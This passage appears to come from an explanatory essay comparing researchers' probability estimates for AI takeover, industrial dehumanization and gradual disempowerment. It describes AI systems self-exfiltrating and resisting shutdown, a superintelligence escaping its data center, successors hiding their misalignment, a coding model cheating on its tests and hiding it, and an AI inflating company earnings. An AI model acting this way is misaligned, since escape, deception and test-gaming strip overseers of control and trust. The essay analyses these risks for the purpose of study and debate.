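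Christiano largely accepted this, replying that his credences add little beyond quantifying a basic stance, which he summarised in three claims. The first is that AI takeover is a real possibility and not an exotic scenario. The second is that by the time people build powerful AI, the world will probably be changing fast enough for a lot to happen within ten years. The third is that the world is reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures, because nothing outside the system corrects those.

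The commenter replied that he agreed with all of it. Yet he had just said that, apart from the Knightian uncertainty, he differed from Christiano mainly in being more sceptical of existential risk outside takeover. If the world isn't robust against "other failures," 7% for everything except takeover seems low. He may have been agreeing only with the general stance. Or he may have left many of the other failures in his unclassified third, in which case the disagreement is smaller than it appears from the published figures.

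### Ngo's other remarks on political and multi-agent risk

If the reply is Ngo's, his other writing might show what he would now put in the unclassified third, but he doesn't seem to have published a revised split. He is familiar with structural risk. When he sorted alignment researchers into five clusters, he named one the "structural risk cluster" and said its members think doom is more likely than not because of systemic risks. He was describing other people's views, though, and didn't say how likely he thought they were to be right.

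Ngo's more political worry is that a law requiring companies to satisfy a regulator with a safety case would be very vulnerable to regulatory capture, because the regulator would have enormous freedom to decide what counts as adequate. The law could backfire badly if the regulator wasn't very concerned about the most important threats. A regulator meant to prevent a takeover might then approve the system that takes over, and a reader could classify that future as either structural failure or takeover.

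Ngo is also sceptical of one route to takeover, in which AI systems copy themselves onto outside computers and support themselves there. He argues that they would have to live on the fringes of society and fight off attempts to shut them down, while keeping pace with leading AI companies on far less computing power. Hjalmar Wijk agreed that they would struggle to compete, but thought that shutting them all down might be quite hard, since anyone can buy or rent suitable chips with minimal identity checks. Ngo considers expert-level or superhuman hacking a more plausible threat. Both are routes to takeover, so this distinction does not change the structural share.

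His later political writing is also hard to convert into a split. On *ricraz's shortform*, a reader asked Ngo why he was uninterested in almost all commonly proposed AI governance interventions. Someone could reject those proposals because he thinks political failure is unlikely, or reject them while thinking it is very likely.

Ngo's doubt about alignment itself is more relevant to the reply. Looking back on an old argument about whether to ostracise people who make AI more capable, he wrote that both sides should have asked what they meant by alignment research and capabilities research, and whether anyone could draw a clear line between them. He began to work on that question in 2024. The reply's 60–40 race depends on "solving alignment" being a distinct task that people can finish before a takeover. If nobody can say which research counts towards that task, it is hard to say what would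 count as solving alignment first.

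## Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate: 35% early loss of control, then 50% industrial replacement

Neither Christiano nor the researcher who answered him estimated the probability of structural failure. Andrew Critch, who wrote the Production Web story, did so in October 2024, and he rated it more likely than people losing control of an AI system. Critch is a mathematician who does part-time AI research at the University of California, Berkeley, and he had co-founded a health care company that uses AI. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) explains that choice of work to the effective altruism community. He thought AI had about an 85% chance of driving humanity extinct.

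### Two routes to extinction

Critch's 85% is the sum of two probabilities. He puts 35% on people losing control of one of the first few artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems in a way that leads to extinction. AGI roughly means AI that can match people at almost any mental task, though the term has no settled definition and Critch doesn't offer one. He puts the other 50% on people getting past that danger but gradually handing the economy over to AI and dying out as a result, a process he calls *industrial dehumanization*.

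| | Early loss of control | Industrial dehumanization |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 35% | 50% |
| When it most likely becomes unavoidable | Before 2030 (28 points) | 2030–2040 (40 points) |
| When the last people die in that case | Before 2040 | 2040–2050 |
| Points outside that period | 7 | 10 |

Extinction can become unavoidable years before it happens. For example, people might lose control of a system in 2029, and the last of them might die in 2038. Critch places 80% of each probability in one period, which leaves 17 of the 85 points without a date. When a reader questioned him, he described the whole 85% as the chance that everyone is dead by 2050. That is slightly stronger than his original claim, because some of the 17 points could fall later. In the same reply he gave 80% of the 50 points as 44 instead of 40, which was probably a slip that he later corrected.

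Two more figures follow from the estimate, although Critch doesn't state them:

- structural share: 50 ÷ 85 ≈ 59%
- chance of extinction by industrial dehumanization for people who escape the early loss of control: 50 ÷ (100 − 35) = 50 ÷ 65 ≈ 77%

The 77% better reflects how worried Critch is about the economy. If researchers eliminated the early risk of losing control, and the 77% risk of industrial dehumanization stayed the same, the total risk would fall only from 85% to 77%. If they prevented industrial dehumanization but did nothing about control, it would fall to 35%.

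The 59% structural share is less secure than the 85% total. If Critch moved eight percentage points from industrial dehumanization to loss of control, the total would stay at 85%, but the structural share would fall to just under half.

His total also covers less than Christiano's, because it counts only extinction. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he said he always uses "existential risk" to mean a risk to the existence of the human species, because people argue much less about what extinction is than about what would be equally bad. A permanent dictatorship that kept people alive would therefore fall within his 15% for survival, whereas Christiano would count it in his 46%.

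Critch gives no figure for misuse. His estimates of 35% and 50% add up to 85%, which leaves no room for a terrorist wiping out humanity with an engineered virus, unless he would count that under one of his two headings.

### From automated companies to an economy without people

Industrial dehumanization can happen even if every AI system obeys its owner. It begins as the Production Web does, with companies automating to keep up with their rivals, and for a while nearly everyone gains. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the harms AI could do to whole societies, tells a new version of the story in which goods become cheaper and life improves in almost every country. Most people who lose their jobs get generous severance packages, some large enough to retire on.

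Automated companies then start to prefer trading with one another. An automated freight company might settle a contract with an automated mine in seconds, but have to wait until Monday for a mine whose managers have gone home. Critch and Russell think the pressure to work faster internally and the pressure to deal with others who work fast push companies towards a closed loop, in which they don't have to buy from people or sell to them. For example, the mine supplies metal to a factory, which builds robots and trucks that dig and carry more metal.

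Production without people is already common in nature. Critch and Russell give the example of algal blooms, which take energy from the sun and materials from the sea, and sometimes release toxins that harm swimmers. An automated economy could likewise harm people as a side effect.

By 2024 Critch was calling the industries that can build and maintain machines, including mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, the *machine economy*. The *human economy* consists of industries that serve people and not machines, such as health care, agriculture, education and entertainment. He expects the machine economy to flourish and the human economy to languish. For example, a company that wants land for solar panels might outbid a wheat farmer whose customers no longer earn wages. Enough of these sales would leave little wheat, even though each one was legal and voluntary.

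Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives reasons to doubt that governments would intervene. In one version of the story, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their own rules or lose importance. Antitrust law doesn't help either, because courts look for harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods.

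Later, human dependence makes the process harder to stop. Critch and Russell compare people to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can't digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees. They also point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate. In their story, the best ending is a planned shutdown of the automated companies, followed by decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. In the worst, people fight a war with the companies or die before anyone organises a defence. Critch and Russell don't estimate how likely each ending is.

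In Critch's estimate, the deaths come from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. That claim relies on what he and the AI researcher David Krueger called the human fragility thesis. As he explained it to the Future of Life Institute, people depend on many physical conditions that machines don't need. An economy that doesn't need breathable air, for example, has no commercial reason to preserve it.

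### Harm that is nobody's fault

Critch held the general view for years before he put a number on it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked what existential risks AI development might bring over the next century and how technical research could address them. In the interview about that work, Critch said existential risk was most likely to come from *externalities*, which are harms that fall on people outside a transaction. For example, when Alice drives to work, she gets all the benefit of arriving on time, but everyone shares the pollution. Her own share of the harm is too small to make her take the bus.

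His other example was a patient who gets a big medical bill because nobody checked whether her insurance covered the appointment. The doctor, the person who booked the appointment and the insurance company could each have caught the problem. None of them wanted her to go without care, and none was clearly responsible. Critch expected companies to work hard on the kinds of safety that are obviously their job, because the public would be furious if they didn't. He worried about failures that involve several companies or countries, with none clearly responsible for preventing them.

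Critch and Russell built their 2023 classification around this concern. They first ask whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the AI technology that causes the harm. If there is no such group, they classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility"; otherwise, they ask what the group expected and intended. Their real-world example of diffusion is the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off US share prices within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this might not always be possible.

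### People who accept replacement

In the 2024 estimate, Critch expects 1–10% of people to go along willingly with the dehumanization of the economy, an explanation that is much less prominent in the earlier stories. He calls their attitude *successionism*, meaning they expect machines to replace humanity within our lifetimes and accept it. He expects them to gain power as the economy changes, but eventually to die too.

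People could arrive at this attitude for different reasons. Some care more about their own goals than about everyone else's survival, and Critch compares them to tobacco companies that get rich by making other people sick. Others are focused on something they want soon and don't think about what follows. A misanthrope might want to punish humanity for harming the environment. Someone else might regard AI systems as humanity's children, or love one enough to find the sacrifice beautiful. These people can work together without agreeing on their reasons or even revealing them.

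Successionism strengthens a weak point in the Production Web story. A reader of the 2021 essay had asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would use its resources against their interests. The 2021 and 2023 versions depend on a failure of alignment, because the companies' objectives come from a training process that nobody fully understands and turn out to be incompatible with human survival. The 2024 version works even if the AI is perfectly obedient, because some of the people giving the orders don't care whether humanity survives. Critch concludes that technical work on obedience won't solve the problem.

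Successionism only partly answers that reader, and Critch doesn't present it as an answer. Most shareholders presumably want to live. The 1–10% would have to gain enough wealth and influence to overcome the other 90% or more, and he doesn't show in detail how they would.

Successionism also makes industrial dehumanization harder to distinguish from misuse, because a misanthrope who uses obedient AI to help destroy humanity is deliberately using it to do great harm. Critch and Russell's classification would still put the catastrophe under diffuse responsibility if thousands of companies contributed and no single group was accountable, but someone who classifies by intention might call it misuse. If 10 of the 50 points moved to misuse, the structural share would fall from 59% to about 47% (40 ÷ 85).

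### What the numbers rest on

Critch's two main kinds of evidence are both private. For his AGI dates, he cites years of AI research and forecasting practice that began in 2010, including practice at recognising hype. He says he can't convey this experience briefly in a blog post and doesn't expect debate to change his mind. He may well be a good forecaster, but other people can't check his record.

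Critch's evidence for successionism comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Many colleagues told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. In 2020, he told the Future of Life Institute that some computer scientists had said to him that of course AI would drive people extinct, and that the field's job was to build their successors.

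These conversations are decent evidence that successionists exist, but weaker evidence of how many there are, because Critch didn't conduct a survey and a person who thinks extinction is inevitable doesn't necessarily welcome it. He also gives the same 1–10% range for AI developers and for humanity as a whole, without explaining why the two should match. This may not matter much if AI developers have far more influence over the outcome than other people.

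Critch doesn't show how he gets from 1–10% of people to a 50% chance of extinction. To do that, he would need to estimate how much of the economy successionists will control, how quickly that part could do without everyone else, and how likely governments are to stop it in time. A reader could accept that every step of the Production Web story is possible and still give the whole story a 5% probability. Critch doesn't derive the 35% either, and spends little time on it because he thinks the effective altruism community already takes loss of control seriously.

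Critch presents the combined 85% as a forecast he wants people to change. He thinks the best way to reduce the 35% risk of early loss of control is regulation that allows many uses of AI but bans fully automated AI research. His readers disagreed about whether anyone will be frightened enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. To reduce the 50% risk of industrial replacement, he wants worldwide agreement to protect industries that serve people.

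Critch's company belongs to one of those industries, so he has a stake in the argument, though he says his concern about multipolar risks came before his move into health care. He had worked on the control problem since 2012 when he concluded, around 2015 or 2016, that people would neglect multipolar risks even more. He still spends one to one and a half days a week on control. The neglect he expected is a good reason to work on multipolar risks, but it isn't evidence that they are likely to kill everyone.

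### Replacement after a loss of control

The two routes could easily overlap. An AI system might escape control in 2028 and then run mines and factories until people had nothing left to live on, and the deaths would look just like those caused by industrial dehumanization.

When a reader asked how the two scenarios relate, Critch explained that he counts a future with both entirely in the 35%. He regards the loss of control as the main cause, since people can't prevent their extinction after that point. The 50% covers only futures without an early loss of control, which he had hoped the word "additional" would make clear.

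The rule makes his sum valid but also lowers the structural share. If 10 of the 35 points were cases of this kind, classifying them by how people died would give a structural share of 60 ÷ 85, or about 71%. Critch doesn't say how many of the 35 points are such cases, so readers can't calculate this share from his actual figures.

### Would something faster kill everyone first?

The same reader doubted that anyone would die by industrial dehumanization, because AI powerful enough to drive people extinct within a decade would probably make attack much easier than defense. Even if people solved the control problem, someone might use such technology to kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident, long before the economy displaced them.

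Critch agreed that if everyone is dead by 2035, loss of control is the most likely reason. But his estimate runs to about 2050, and a process that becomes unavoidable in the 2030s can take another ten years or more to finish.

His reply explains the dates but leaves much of the objection unanswered. AI will presumably be more powerful in the 2030s than in the 2020s, so a terrorist or a careless weapons laboratory would have better tools, and a slow process would give them more time to use those tools. Critch could answer that almost everyone with power would try to prevent a massacre, while many of the same people would sell land to the highest bidder. Society might then defend itself well against sudden attacks but not against ordinary competition. This argument is plausible, but he doesn't make it in his reply.

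If the objection is right, the total could still be 85%, but some of the 50 points would move from the structural share to deaths by misuse or accident.

### Can people keep the rules on their side?

Critch's remedy is for humanity to achieve *regulatory capture*, which normally means an industry gaining control over the officials who regulate it. He wants people to act as a special interest group, with machines on the other side. Hospitals and farms make money only while there are people to treat and feed, so their owners have a commercial reason to lobby for laws that keep people alive. He thinks that successful products often bring about more change than arguments do, and that ChatGPT did far more to make policymakers aware of AGI than all earlier reports and papers.

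The reader asked how people could keep this up without any economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they couldn't. He said that, almost by definition, people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He chose health care because patients are its final customers and so still have some influence over it. He gave humanity about a 15% chance of succeeding.

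He concedes most of the point. Patients have influence as customers only while they can pay, and people without wages would need savings, investments or government support. Governments could tax away the savings and investments or stop paying the support, so people would need political power to protect their economic power. Another reader suspected that automated industries would use so many resources that none would be left for health care, even if nobody automated health care itself. If these readers are right, starting health care companies looks less useful and Critch's 77% looks more reasonable.

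Another reader gave a better reason to lower the 77%. People who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. The main difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction is coming and on which policies would prevent it, and AI could help with both. A slow process would also give them years to use that help. Critch's scenario depends on these people failing to act together for a decade or more while they can still prevent extinction, and this is the step that most needs a better argument.

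### Checking the AGI dates

In October 2024 Critch gave a 20% chance that someone would develop AGI in 2025 and an 80% chance that someone would do so by the end of 2029. People still disagree about whether it has happened. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (2026), believes that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 are as smart as a person and that AGI is already here.

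*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives reasons for doubt. In July 2026, AI models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. Researchers were testing them on simulated vending machine businesses and as managers of a real cafe and shop, where the models had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Management software takes over this kind of work at the start of the Production Web story, so by that standard the events in the story had barely begun.

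Critch gave an 80% chance that AGI would not arrive in 2025, so if it didn't, that is only weak evidence against his forecast. His later deadline, the end of 2029, has not passed. Removing the 20% for 2025 and changing nothing else leaves a 75% chance (60 ÷ 80) that AGI arrives before then.

A delay in AGI's arrival wouldn't necessarily lower Critch's estimate of the danger. He gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2030, and he places 80% of the risk from early loss of control, or 28 of the 35 percentage points, in the same period. If he is nearly certain that AGI will come eventually, the chance of a fatal loss of control is about 35% whether AGI arrives before 2030 (28 ÷ 80) or later (7 ÷ 20).

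The split would change more if Andreessen were right. If half of the 35 points came from systems that already exist and that people have kept under control, removing those 17.5 points would leave 17.5 for loss of control, 50 for industrial dehumanization and 15 for survival. The chance of extinction would then be 67.5 ÷ 82.5, or about 82%, and industrial dehumanization's share of that risk would rise to 50 ÷ 67.5, or about 74%. As more early AGI systems turn out to be controllable, someone with Critch's beliefs should worry relatively more about the economy. However, he allows several years between the point of no return and the last deaths, so it may be hard to tell whether people have avoided losing control.

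None of the titles of Critch's posts on the forum LessWrong between that estimate and March 2026 mentions a new split. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, published in March 2026, he was still concerned about extinction. He believed that some people who try to raise awareness of AI risk are increasing it by encouraging enmity, which can lead to conflict and then to catastrophe. He already expected armed conflict to be one of the ways industrial dehumanization would kill people, but he didn't say how many percentage points he would assign to it.

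## Researchers who trace most of the risk to misaligned takeover

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, worries mainly about AI systems taking over, whereas Critch rates economic replacement above an early loss of control. When someone in a 2026 online discussion asked Shlegeris how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next ten years, he gave a figure for takeover instead, "like 35%" over that period. He said takeover was the main reason he expects massive numbers of deaths in the next decade.

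Shlegeris and Critch could both be right. Shlegeris was talking about the decade ending in 2036, whereas Critch thinks industrial dehumanization would most likely kill the last people between 2040 and 2050. Shlegeris was also talking only about deaths, so his remark doesn't cover a permanent dictatorship or a slow loss of influence that people live through. He may also think takeover is the largest part of existential risk, but he didn't say so.

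In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of living people in expectation and has about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction. His colleague Shlegeris mostly agrees. The figure of half is an average across all the ways a takeover could go, not a prediction of what a typical takeover would do.

### What counts as a takeover, and as a death

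Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all the power held by Earth's civilizations. The systems must be acting egregiously against their developer's intentions and must not be controlled by any other group of people, which excludes human takeover.

Greenblatt's definition also excludes power that AI systems buy, as long as they largely keep their agreements. Greenblatt would therefore not count Critch's industrial dehumanization as a takeover if it happened through legal purchases. Clarke and Martin still could, because they classify by who rules at the end. Takeover and structural failure thus overlap less under Greenblatt's definition than under theirs.

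His unusually wide definition of death includes people whom AI systems make extremely different without their consent, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the new rulers. It excludes people who willingly have their minds copied onto computers. He counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover causes everyone to die, by this definition, within 300 years. In a later exchange, Greenblatt said he imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years, though full extinction might take considerably longer.

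### Why some people might survive

Greenblatt thinks that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, which might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the Earth apart for materials. But he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that the AI systems could eventually reach. An AI system that cared about people only slightly might therefore keep them alive, even if it destroyed the biosphere and kept them in a shelter.

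Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance of at least this much motivation. AI systems might themselves care slightly about people, or they might trade with someone who does, such as an alien civilization they meet later. He includes deals between parties who can never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

Greenblatt then allows a 20% chance that a small motivation to spare people isn't enough. The AI systems might be so impatient that even a month's delay seems too long, or they might never get around to something they care so little about. Several of them might also be racing to expand and unable to coordinate, so that any system that spared people would fall behind. This resembles Critch's Production Web, except that AI systems already hold all the power when the race begins. Greenblatt counts deaths from such a race as takeover deaths,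 although competition among many systems causes them.

Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. Greenblatt improves the odds a little because AI systems might care about people much more than this, or might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds two other causes of death:

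| Cause of death, given a takeover | Effect short of certain extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
| AI systems want people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row applies only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. If the causes don't overlap, the extinction figures add up to 15 + 4 + (0.85 × 5), or about 23%, close to his 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share killed across all takeovers is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or roughly half.

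The number of AI systems also affects the last row. Greenblatt thinks that having many rogue systems makes it more likely that one would benefit from killing huge numbers of people, perhaps with a pandemic. Weaker systems might also kill more people than stronger ones, because they would find it harder to take power any other way.

### Objections to the fatality figures

One reader shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at 10–15% at most. The reader argued that AI would care about actual people only if alignment work had gone very well, in which case there probably wouldn't have been a takeover. Using the 15% figure and Greenblatt's 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough, industrial expansion would kill most people in about 88% of takeovers (1 − 0.15 × 0.8).

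This is a good objection because a takeover would be evidence about the AI system's values. It isn't decisive, since a system could care too little about people to leave them in charge but enough to spend a billionth of its resources on them. Still, Greenblatt's 85% is the least secure number in his calculation, and his conclusion depends heavily on it.

Other readers doubted that a takeover would kill an intermediate share of humanity. One compared takeover to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while only a few kill around 35% or 50% of the passengers. He also expected people to fight back if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, which would give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He put 29% on extinction or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, 8% on AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% on it killing fewer than 1%.

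He concluded that about 89% of people would die given a takeover. That figure follows if takeovers make up exactly the first 37 points and half of humanity dies on average in the 8-point group, because (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%. But some takeovers might kill almost nobody. If those made up 20 of the 63 points, the average would be 33 ÷ 57, or about 58%, which is much closer to Greenblatt's estimate.

Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. He thinks a moderate disagreement about deaths shouldn't change what most people do, because humanity would lose control of its future in any case.

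### Combining the two estimates

Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover by Greenblatt's conditional figures gives:

- expected share of people killed: 0.35 × 0.50 ≈ 17%
- extinction: 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

The 9% is only an illustration, because it combines two people's numbers, which cover different periods. Shlegeris's 35% covers takeovers in the next ten years, while Greenblatt allows another 300 years for the last people to die, so the 9% is not a forecast of extinction by 2036. Christiano's figures also imply that about half of takeovers kill most people, since he assigned 11 of his 22 percentage points for takeover to that outcome, but he counted only deaths within ten years of powerful AI.

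Greenblatt's estimate of takeover is similar to Shlegeris's. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), he puts the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%. Calculated from his numbers alone, the expected death toll is about 18–20% of humanity and the chance of extinction is 9–10%. The two are colleagues who discuss these questions with each other, so their estimates are not independent and their agreement adds little evidence.

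Neither researcher seems to have published matching probabilities for human takeover, war or gradual disempowerment, so their structural share can't be computed. Takeover at 35% would be more than half of the total only if all the other paths together totaled less than 35%. Both may well believe this, but the published figures don't establish it.

Greenblatt's account of how a takeover might happen also involves a good deal of competition. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, after which four or five years' worth of progress might happen in a single year. He worries that AI systems doing this research carelessly would build successors that are worse aligned and better at hiding it. People would see warning signs, but competitive pressure would keep them from stopping. If scenarios are classified by their earliest cause, this one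 could count as structural failure.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted much of this story but not its ending. He could imagine an AI system running a company and inflating its quarterly earnings until the company collapsed, but that seemed to him more like flash crashes throughout the economy than a takeover. Greenblatt agreed that such incidents were likely, and suggested that companies might keep the rate of cheating low while the remaining cases became more severe. If Patel is right that the damage would stop at such crashes, part of Greenblatt's 35–40% belongs under accidents or structural failure, or isn't an existential catastrophe.

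### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, hold the most extreme version of the view that takeover dominates. Their 2025 book on superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people at everything) is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which both helped write, states more carefully that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction."

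Soares made the same claim in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), where he called building superintelligence anytime soon a "death sentence." He objects to the word "risk," which he compares to people in a car heading for a cliff discussing "gravity risk." He didn't give a percentage, but he said the estimates of some heads of AI companies, such as 25%, are too low.

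These claims assume that someone builds superintelligence. Soares thinks governments could still agree on a global ban, and most of his hope comes from humanity backing off. Calculating a total probability of catastrophe would also require the chance that a ban fails, which he doesn't estimate. Alexander's 2023 list put Yudkowsky's estimate above 90%, and if all of that was takeover, less than 10 percentage points remained for all other paths.

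They consider other paths so unlikely because they think superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it. Soares says that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that training gives the systems drives nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and computers, so a superintelligence would keep building until people had nowhere to live and died as a side effect. Human takeover is very unlikely on this view because a superintelligence wouldn't obey the dictator who built it.

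Soares doesn't think that ending the competition between developers would be enough either. When the host suggested that companies could join in one slow, careful project, he answered, "That still kills us," arguing that the first attempt has to succeed and people's first theories are always a little wrong. He describes a "suicide race" that no single company can stop by shutting down, so competition affects whether someone builds superintelligence, but he thinks building it would have the same result without competition. Critch, by contrast, thinks competition could kill everyone even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

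Greenblatt and Soares disagree about whether a superintelligence that cared slightly about humans would spare anyone. Soares accepts that it might have some drives related to humans, but doubts that happy, healthy people would best satisfy them. He points out that people cared somewhat about wolves and bred them into dogs. Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, even when he counts drastically changing people without their consent as killing them. They mostly disagree about how often a weak concern for humans would be concern for the people actually alive at the time.

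Soares's evidence doesn't seem strong enough to show that a much smarter system would care nothing at all about people. He cites chatbots that encourage users' delusions and a coding model that cheated on its tests and then hid the cheating better. These cases show only that training can produce behaviour its developers didn't want. Soares himself warns that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good values, because systems with strange values might behave well there too.

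The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer agrees with about half of what they say but thinks the book proves a fair bit less than it claims and depends on two further premises that it barely argues for. Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence predates the recent examples. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on April Fools' Day 2022 and wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment or even try very hard.

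Soares usually describes a single superintelligence. In his example, it escapes from its data center and makes smaller versions of itself that run on computers nobody knew could run AI. This scenario is closest to single-system takeover, even though it involves many versions of the system. But he doesn't think superintelligence has to arrive at a single moment, and his argument doesn't require that only one exists.

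Yudkowsky has argued against the hope that a variety of AI systems would check one another's power. He says that creating many equally powerful systems with different goals wouldn't save us, partly because they might cooperate well enough to act as one. In his view, a takeover by many systems would therefore end much as a takeover by one would.

Soares is much less confident about the route than about the outcome. He compares the situation to a six-year-old playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where anyone can predict the winner but not how the board will look just before the end. This helps explain why he and Yudkowsky don't divide the risk by route. A war or an economic collapse might come first, but they would still expect a superintelligence to decide what happened afterwards.

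## Researchers who expect gradual replacement but disagree on whether it is a catastrophe

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who wants to speed up AI development, expects AI systems to end up running the world without seizing it. In a 2023 online discussion, he put the probability of doom in the single digits, if doom means AI systems suddenly take over without people's consent and then quickly kill everyone. He gave a higher probability to human extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods, but didn't say how much higher. The post with these estimates is almost certainly his, because another participant connected it to a comment "Matthew" had posted that May, which Barnett later acknowledged as his own.

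### The future Barnett thought most likely

In Barnett's scenario, AI improves quickly, but no later jump in general ability is much bigger than the one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so researchers know roughly what is coming. Before AI is dangerous enough to take over, politicians pass laws that let governments monitor computing power and software. AI companies spend billions on safety to pass government audits and win the public's trust. Training tends to produce human-friendly systems, because being good is usually simpler than pretending to be good. Some systems still end up with slightly wrong values, but most of those do not aim to kill everyone.

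Competition then pushes people to automate almost every job, including management, which gives AI systems effective control of the world. Wages fall to nearly zero and people retire. A large welfare state supports anyone who didn't own capital beforehand. Inequality is very high, but the vast majority of people are materially better off than was normal in 2023.

One reader asked how long biological humans would survive after that, and whether any group of them could still change the direction of civilization. Another thought the scenario already contained an existential catastrophe, since subtle misalignment could destroy nearly all the value of the future without any sudden extinction. For example, AI systems that optimize for how satisfied people say they are might spend centuries producing people who are easy to satisfy, and nobody would have the power to correct the systems.

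This objection is strong because comfort doesn't rule out an existential catastrophe. Barnett's most likely future may therefore qualify as one, despite his single-digit figure for doom. That depends on whether people could take back control, which he didn't address in that answer.

Barnett had addressed this in May, in what he called his modal tale of AI doom, which begins in much the same way. The share of economic output that AI and robots produce rises from 10% to nearly 100% within one to ten years, and people keep their titles but hand over the real power. At first almost all the AI systems are happy to work for humans. Their values then drift until they decide to stop listening, and people lose power or die out. Barnett thought this was "somewhat likely" and would be very bad. He didn't put it above 50%, mainly because nothing in the story requires AI systems to deceive anyone, so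 people could ask them to predict the outcome and suggest how to avoid it.

These remarks limit his structural share but don't determine it exactly. If sudden takeover had a 5% probability, the gradual path had 20%, and there were no other risks, the structural share would be 80%. If each had a 5% probability, it would be 50%.

A reader doubted that AI systems' values would drift at all. The reader argued that systems that share people's values would want their successors to share them too, and that all their other motives would outweigh a small stray one. Barnett answered that humans fail to stop their own values from drifting, partly because each step looks harmless. He also expected people to constantly create new AI systems for particular jobs without thinking much about the long-term effect. The reader replied that designers can choose and monitor an AI system's values far more easily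 than a government can control what its citizens believe. That seems right, provided that people are willing to pay for the monitoring. The reader conceded that intense competition might lead everyone to cut back on it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025) give competition of this kind a central role in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society through a series of small improvements in AI, with no abrupt takeover. People control large institutions partly through explicit means such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they can't run without human work, and AI that replaces that work would remove this protection.

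David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six, explained the argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He assumed researchers had solved alignment well enough for AI systems to follow their operators' instructions.

Employers stop hiring people because machines are cheaper and more reliable. Even if everyone would prefer to keep people in charge, a hospital would seem irresponsible if it let a human operate when a machine was safer. Investors then see little reason to pay for universities, because they would earn more from additional machines than from graduates.

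The state loses its reason to treat citizens well. Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for the last two or three hundred years mainly because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. Citizens who live on a government income would have lots of free time and a strong reason to campaign for a bigger payment. They would put constant pressure on the government while no longer producing wealth, and countries that shut them out of politics might do better than countries that didn't.

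Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Groups with very harmful customs used to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that believed in neither violence nor sex. This selection pressure on customs is weaker now that the world is richer and more culturally uniform. AI systems could also begin creating ideas and passing them to one another, and those ideas could spread without being good for people.

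Kulveit and colleagues think that losses in one area cause losses in the others. Economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. For instance, if a country's citizens lost their wages, the government might get most of its tax revenue from a few automated companies. Those companies could then pay for media that make further automation seem natural, and the government would be reluctant to regulate the firms that fund it. Voters might want to stop the economic changes but have already lost the political means to do so.

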